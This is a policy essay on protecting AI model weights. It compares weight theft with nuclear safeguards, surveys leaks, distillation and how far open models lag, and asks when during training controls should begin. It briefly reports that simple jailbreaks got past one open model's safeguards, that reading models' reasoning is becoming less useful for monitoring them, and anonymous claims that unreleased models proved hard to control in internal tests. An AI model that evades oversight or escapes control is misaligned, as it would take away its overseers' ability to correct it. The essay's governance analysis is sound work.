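When monitoring fails, a government can still search for stolen plutonium. It can do much less about a stolen copy of a model, although the thief needs expensive hardware to run it. Even if nothing leaks, a determined rival may reach the same capability another way, as Pakistan did when it could not buy a reprocessing plant. A control on weights therefore mostly gains time, and its value depends on how much time it gains.

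### Recovering plutonium and recovering a file

In August 1994 German police, whose undercover officers had posed as buyers, seized about 360 grams of plutonium that smugglers had flown from Moscow to Munich. The seizure ended the danger from that material, which was less than a twentieth of the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Someone with 8 kg would still have to turn it into metal parts, which the IAEA expects to take at least a week. If police find the plutonium before then, they have reversed the loss. The material will still exist even if the search is long, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years.

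Police can also seize a drive that holds stolen weights, but they cannot know whether it is the only copy. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with published models. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can't make sure those copies are fixed either, because people who have downloaded a model can ignore an update. With a closed model, the developer can fix the version that every customer uses.

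Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in about a week. The company announced it on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers who applied. In early March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops. The leak probably did not involve a break-in at Meta, which had already given the files to many outsiders. In July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the episode is poor evidence of how much damage a leaked leading model could do.

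The largest models are now much harder to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That is more than 400 times as many as the smallest LLaMA. Like Kimi K3, it can need dozens of data-centre chips. A laptop owner with a stolen model this large could do little with it. A criminal group could rent the chips, and a hostile state would probably have its own, but either could run only as many copies at once as its chips allowed.

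This need for hardware is a weaker obstacle than the work of turning plutonium into a bomb. Each bomb uses up plutonium, whereas a thief can run the same weights for years. Cloud companies might refuse to host a stolen model if they could recognise it. Bengio and colleagues describe research on hidden patterns in weights and on tests of whether one model descends from another, but making these methods withstand deliberate changes to the model remains unsolved. The methods also would not stop a thief who owned the chips.

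Unlike plutonium, stolen weights lose some of their value over time. Anyone who kept a copy of the original LLaMA now has a model far worse than those available for free. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, when the hardware to run it will probably be cheaper.

Nobody can reliably undo a leak, so developers have a reason to limit what a leaked model would know. They can do this by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, the model may also lose knowledge that honest users need.

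### The record of weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as getting into Microsoft's email systems. LLaMA presumably does not count as a theft because Meta had distributed the files itself.

The closest case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through a cloud provider, and reached the company's development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Fireworks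 updated its notice on 9 November to include datasets and other AI-related data. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported that these included incomplete model weights belonging to some customers.

This changes the record, but only to a limited extent. Fireworks is a host, and the weights belonged to its customers. The usefulness of an incomplete set of weights depends on what is missing. The case shows that a developer's own security may not be enough, because a model is also exposed wherever another company stores it.

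OpenAI and Anthropic each had a security incident in the autumn of 2026, and neither company found that anyone had gained access to model weights. By early December, no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a complete closed model.

That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The developer might never notice, and a government that had stolen a model would want to keep it secret. The record is more informative about ordinary criminals, because they usually try to sell what they take. 林 links the Fireworks breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to models. Google's security researchers found that this fraud could cost a victim up to $100,000 a day. Stolen access is ready to use, whereas a buyer of stolen weights might need dozens of expensive chips, so criminals may have had little reason to steal the weights.

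### Pakistan's change of route

In 1978, France withdrew from its contract to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. By then Pakistan also had a uranium enrichment project. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned home around the end of 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs and was working on enrichment in Pakistan by 1976. The French decision therefore closed one of the two routes the government was following.

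Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but it probably could have built a weapon much earlier. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify to Congress that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. That was twelve years after the French withdrawal, but the restriction cannot account for the whole delay, because a French plant would also have taken years to build and inspectors would have been watching it. Pakistan later built its own reactors and separated plutonium.

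The restriction still had some value because enrichment required Pakistan to buy specialised equipment abroad, which gave other governments a chance to notice and interfere. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment project. These measures made enrichment harder but did not prevent it.

Khan had taken knowledge, which is as easy to copy as a file. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Urenco could not get its designs back. But the recipients still had to manufacture and run many precise machines, and Libya had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Someone who receives a finished AI model has much less left to build.

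### Other routes to a powerful model

Guarding existing weights does not stop a developer from training a powerful model itself, which is legal in most places. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but others can benefit if one of them publishes the result. The uranium Pakistan enriched stayed in Pakistan, whereas Moonshot AI trained and published Kimi K3, giving every government and criminal group that could run the model a way around controls on weaker closed models.

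#### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's weights stay on their servers, so even the best protection against stealing them does not stop distillation.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers used this approach to turn the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca, training it on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations picked up a larger model's style much better than its factual knowledge. Better examples can transfer more, and in January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, many with written reasoning, to improve the mathematical ability of several smaller models. DeepSeek owned the stronger model, as developers often do when they use distillation to make a cheaper version.

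Distilling a competitor's model helps a developer catch up but is unlikely to put it far ahead, because the training examples come from a model that already exists. The developer still needs chips, a model to start from and continued access to the competitor's answers. Controls on that access are therefore more relevant to distillation than security for the weights, but they can never be complete, because any answers a company sells could be used as training material.

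The United States began to act on unauthorised distillation in 2026, when the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum and members of Congress proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, has called for further steps because it sees gaps in both. Penalties might deter companies that want to do business in the United States, but they would do less against a developer already cut off from the American market. They also cannot remove what a model has learned from answers collected earlier.

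#### Leaked research ideas

A rival that learns a leading developer's training methods, or algorithmic insights, can save time as well as money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that for language models from 2012 to 2023, improvements in such methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned two years of improvements at once could do with 1,000 chips what had previously taken 8,000. The leak would weaken controls on chips as well as on weights.

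Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that leaks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. The study sets out five levels of protection for ideas, in addition to the levels for weights. The top two levels may require shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

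Those limits would hamper a company whose researchers need to exchange ideas, so a developer might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its methods. Protecting the weights also helps protect the methods, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods behind them.

### How far open models lag behind

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough estimate of how long guarding closed weights can delay someone who is willing to use an open model. If the best open model is three months behind, a thief who takes a new closed model on its release day gets that level of ability about three months sooner than by waiting for an open model.

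*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests into one score for general ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, had done so 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and its weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

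The 93-day figure is historical and does not predict when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models with 368 points. It is also measured from public release, and as Raschka notes, developers may have had equally good private models earlier. A thief who took one of those would gain more time.

Epoch AI, which has separate indexes for general ability and cybersecurity, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. The leading open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its cybersecurity score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The gap would also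 have been smaller, about four or five months, when GLM-5.3 came out in August.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model did relatively worse on the long attacks, although AISI considers the evidence from the simulations weaker because there were fewer of them than short tasks.

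| Source | What it measures | Lag of the leading open model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks, by release date | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, by release date | Just under 7 months |

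The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from after January 2025, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or not, so public scores may understate the gap.

The trend is also uncertain. AISI's range is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Raschka's figures at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3. The trend depends heavily on whether Chinese companies continue to publish their best models. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so if only American open models had been available, the time gained would have been almost twice as long.

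#### One average, several abilities

A general score can hide large differences between abilities. Suppose one model scores 90 on biology and 50 on programming, while another scores 50 and 90. Both average 70, but a regulator worried about pathogens should treat them very differently.

GLM-5.3 shows such a difference even within cybersecurity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Z.ai's own tests, the model was slightly ahead of the best American models at finding known software flaws. On one benchmark it scored 84.5 percent, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But on a test of exploiting flaws it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Judging by these results, a control on closed weights would have gained no time for finding flaws and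 some time for exploiting them.

Developers can also narrow a gap by concentrating on one ability. Axios reported that Chinese laboratories were tuning their open models to be better at security work. The gap can widen when a closed model suddenly improves, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat that jump, or how far behind they were outside cybersecurity. The three-month and six-month figures are therefore not a safe guide to the gap for biological weapons.

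### When a delay of months is worth its cost

Gekker and colleagues warn that a foreign power that stole weights could erase years of technological advantage. That is plausible if the foreign power is far behind and cannot use open models, or if it also learns enough to train better models. For a group that would otherwise download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the measured gaps suggest that stolen weights would bring a gain of months.

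A head start of a few months can still be useful if defenders know what to do with it. Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from showing that its restrictions helped. The head start matters because, in their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

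Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed a repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on recent versions of Firefox from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders may therefore still be exposed when an open model catches up, even if they have used their head start to find thousands of flaws.

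By late October, security teams were dealing with a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain on those teams partly as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing software. The four months had not been enough to finish the repairs, but defenders would probably have been worse off if attackers had got the same ability in April.

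The best closed models still lead freely available ones at hacking. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and in October the best closed models were still 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. This lead weakens the argument, made by some security writers and in Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in freely available models has made restrictions on the best closed models pointless.

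A short delay helps less against dangers that take years to prepare for. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a government that starts developing a vaccine or building a stockpile when a dangerous model appears may not finish before an open version arrives. The delay then helps mainly if preparation began earlier. A regulator also has to consider the combined effect of many models. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds only a little to what was already available. Leaks can add up in the same way.

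The burden of the delay also falls on different people depending on the control. Securing weights mostly takes money and convenience from the developer, and customers can keep using the model. Restricting open models also deprives defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that, after a break-in, the company analysed the attack with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so that no stolen credentials left its systems. A government would need stronger evidence of danger to justify removing that option than to require better security for a closed model.

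Developers can also reduce the cost by giving the strictest protection to their newest models, especially unreleased ones, and relaxing it only when an open model matches them in every dangerous ability.

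## When during training should a control begin?

A developer's newest unreleased model is often still in training and exists only as a series of checkpoints. Unlike a finished model, a checkpoint may already be very capable but lack the refusals that post-training adds, and the developer may never release it or anything made from it. Arcee AI thought a checkpoint trained on only 59 percent of the planned data was worth publishing. A rule that applied only to finished models would leave such files unprotected for months, but a rule that applied from the first day of training would also cover nearly useless files.

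### Where nuclear safeguards begin

Uranium also becomes gradually more useful between the mine and the reactor, and governments had to decide at what point full safeguards should start. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the standard safeguards agreement under the NPT, excludes mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34, full safeguards begin when material has "a composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication" or for enrichment, and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it.

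Uranium's purity rises gradually, but this rule applies when a batch leaves a plant, which happens on a particular day, and an inspector can take a sample and compare it with the records. The rule also applies early. The uranium still has to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor before it can contribute to a weapon, so inspectors don't have to judge exactly when it becomes dangerous. By the time spent fuel reaches a reprocessing plant, it has been under safeguards for years. The restrictions on reprocessing are a separate, stricter control on a later step.

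Some lighter duties begin before full safeguards apply. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, states must report exports and imports of uranium for nuclear use even when it is not yet refined enough for full safeguards, and those with the Additional Protocol must also report on their mines and ore-processing plants. States must supply the design of a new plant before any nuclear material enters it.

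The line has moved without any change to the treaty text. According to the Stimson Center, the IAEA long placed it at the output of conversion plants, which prepare uranium for enrichment. In 2003 the agency reinterpreted the same paragraph to cover a purified form of uranium produced earlier in the process, which brought Canada's Blind River refinery under safeguards for the first time. Some suppliers later advertised ore concentrate as pure enough for fuel. *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry* explains that the agency's next reinterpretation put some concentrates past the line too, which could create new work for mills that had never dealt with full safeguards. A line based on what a material can be used for can move as the technology changes, but companies and governments may dispute each move.

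Applied directly to AI, the nuclear rule would start the control when a checkpoint is good enough for post-training and leaves the system that trained it. However, a developer can post-train almost any checkpoint, and nobody can measure a model's usefulness as precisely as a laboratory measures the purity of nuclear material. Regulators would need another sign of when the control should begin.

### Four possible triggers

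| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute passes a threshold | Large runs, before they finish | Small but dangerous models, and changes from later tuning | The developer, and a cloud provider through its billing records |
| Tests show a dangerous ability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities nobody tested for, and progress between tests | The developer and any evaluators it admits |
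| The developer first uses the model internally | Powerful models that it never releases | Stored checkpoints that nobody uses | The developer's employees |
| The developer releases the model | Every model that the public can use | Theft before release, and models kept inside the company | Everyone |

#### Training compute

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips. At the speed Sastry and colleagues assume, the run takes about 193 days. It passes the 10^26 threshold on day 39, one fifth of the way through. If the developer saves one checkpoint a day, the first 38 fall below the threshold and the other 155 above it. The files from days 38 and 39 are almost identical, but a rule based on compute already used would protect only the file from day 39. The run would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 on day 4.

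Compute is also only a rough guide to what a checkpoint can do. The checkpoint from day 39 may be weaker than a finished model trained with the same 10^26 operations, because developers such as Arcee leave the data richest in mathematics and code for the later phases of training.

California's frontier AI law avoids part of this problem by counting the computation a developer plans to use. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The company in this example would therefore qualify on the first day. But the Act defines a frontier model as one that a developer has trained with more than that number of operations, so it is unclear whether the first 38 checkpoints count as frontier models.

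Later tuning makes compute an even weaker guide. Post-training took roughly 2 percent of the compute for EngGPT2. Adding 2 percent to this run would take 10^25 operations, or about four days on the same chips. In that time the developer could teach the model to reason step by step or use software tools, and removing its refusals would take far less time. The total would rise only from 5 × 10^26 to 5.1 × 10^26 operations, crossing no new threshold.

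*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also improve when they have more time to work on a question, which does not increase their training compute.

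Even counting the operations requires decisions that legislators may not expect. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. Suppose a run reaches 9.5 × 10^25 operations, fails, and restarts from a checkpoint at 8.5 × 10^25. When it gets back to where it was, the chips have performed 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but only 9.5 × 10^25 of them contributed to the current weights. The run has passed the threshold only if the repeated work counts. A clear rule could settle this, but two states might adopt different rules.

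#### Abilities shown in tests

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute thresholds do, and they can catch a small model that a threshold misses. But unfinished models are hard to test. A checkpoint from pretraining has not learned to follow instructions, so evaluators who only ask it questions may underestimate it. To find out what it could do, they have to fine-tune a copy, sometimes on material chosen to bring out a dangerous ability.

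The test can therefore produce a more dangerous file than the one being tested. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of internal models that includes such copies and "helpful-only" versions, which have no built-in refusals. It warns that some internal models may never be evaluated, and recommends an automatic process to decide which ones need it.

Training also continues during evaluation. If the tests took two weeks, the run in the example would advance another 7 percent before the results arrived. Forecasts can help with this delay. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, requires extra safeguards during development for any model the company expects to reach its "Critical" level, even one it never releases. This requirement doesn't cover models that are more dangerous than the company's public ones but fall short of Critical.

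Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that developers would have less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring tests, but would then have to decide which abilities to test for and how.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Such a bar could stop a training run before it produces its most capable checkpoints. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, one of its main methods for monitoring them. Enforcers would therefore need other evidence of safety. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

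#### Public release

Release is the easiest of the four events to observe, and much existing law starts there. Under the California Act, a developer must publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. This does not include giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model. Requiring tests before release makes the control begin a few weeks earlier, but the control still depends on the developer deciding to release something.

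A control that begins at release also does nothing about checkpoints stolen earlier, and it never applies to a model that the company keeps for itself.

#### Internal deployment

Companies commonly use their best models for weeks or months before the public knows about them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

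Some models may now never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees want to reserve future leading models for internal use, while others question whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, but at least the existence of stronger models is public knowledge, because an unreleased version of Claude had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

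If companies adopt the internal-only policy, a control that begins at release will miss their most powerful models. Keeping those models internal would not necessarily protect outsiders. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

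### What regulators learn about internal models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treated internal models as of January 2026. It finds three recurring problems: it is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use, a single assessment soon goes out of date, and regulators have no independent way to learn which models a company has.

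California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that covers the risks of using their models internally and the security of unreleased weights. They must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the Act does not define the word. Internal deployment is the nearest AI equivalent to uranium leaving the plant that produced it, but it may be impossible to date, because a model may begin as an experiment and gradually become something that hundreds of engineers rely on.

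Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A company could therefore use a model internally for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before announcing it, without yet having to mention it in a summary. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential. Confidentiality protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from checking what the company has told the state.

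New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions and also makes large developers register with the state, so officials know which companies to question but not which models those companies have. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably applies when a company uses its own model internally. But developers must give regulators a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. For a model kept in-house, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and hear about serious incidents afterwards.

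A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. This power is stronger than any in the state laws, but officials would first have to know that a company had something worth examining. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model left the developer's custody.

The second problem is that assessments can become outdated, even where a law clearly covers internal use. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to report, it has broken no rule. Both state laws let developers set their own criteria for a substantial change, and the European Code gives them similar discretion.

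Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single type of report that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules. Whenever a developer began using a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would have to write a report arguing that the model was safe to use. These reports would cover models that go into internal use between quarterly summaries, but the developer would still decide what counted as substantial.

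Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to make the trigger less dependent on a company's own description. Regulators could base it on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive systems. Or the rules could apply once the total compute used to run a model passes a set amount. Compute is easier to measure, but the amount used doesn't show whether the work is dangerous. Either rule would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers, because outsiders cannot see most internal use.

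### Checkpoints in the law

The California Act does not mention checkpoints in its definitions or developer duties. Its requirement to describe security for unreleased weights probably covers checkpoints saved after a run passes 10^26 operations, but a court would have to infer this. Commitment 6 of the European Code protects models during training, which should include their checkpoints. Among the rules they compared, Kwon and Casper report no duty that begins when a developer saves a file. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention saved checkpoints only as a difficulty in counting compute.

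This omission matters most for security against theft, because a thief can take a checkpoint before anyone has tested or used it. Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to protect every checkpoint, from the first day of the run, as strongly as they plan to protect the finished model. Developers could then ask to relax the protection for files that tests showed to be harmless. They would have to guard some early files that nobody would want to steal, but they could reduce this burden by deleting checkpoints they no longer need. The duty should last as long as the file exists, because a checkpoint keeps its abilities after training moves on.

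### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating companies rather than models. In their example, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. American regulators supervise many financial firms in a similar way, because financial products change quickly and a failure elsewhere in the firm can make a safe product risky.

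A covered developer would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose major decisions likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous. Nobody would have to decide whether a tuned checkpoint was a new model, because the duty would be the same either way. The rules could also cover more than models, such as employee vetting and the protection of research secrets.

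Spending is easier to check than ability, since companies already keep accounts. But a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms can train leading models that such an attempt would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Arcee's effort cost $20 million, one fiftieth of their example threshold. As training gets cheaper, more companies of that size will be able to build models with abilities that only the leading developers' models have now. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, and they expect that strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They would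 still regulate the largest developers separately, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

The proposal is also clearer about whom to regulate than about when to act. A company that reports every three months can train, copy and use a dangerous checkpoint between reports, and its staff cannot tell from a general duty to manage risk which files need the strictest protection. Legislators could combine the two approaches, using a company's size to decide whether the rules apply and each run's planned compute to decide which checkpoints need protection from the start. California's law already combines revenue with compute, so it would need only a clear rule for checkpoints saved before a run reaches the compute threshold.
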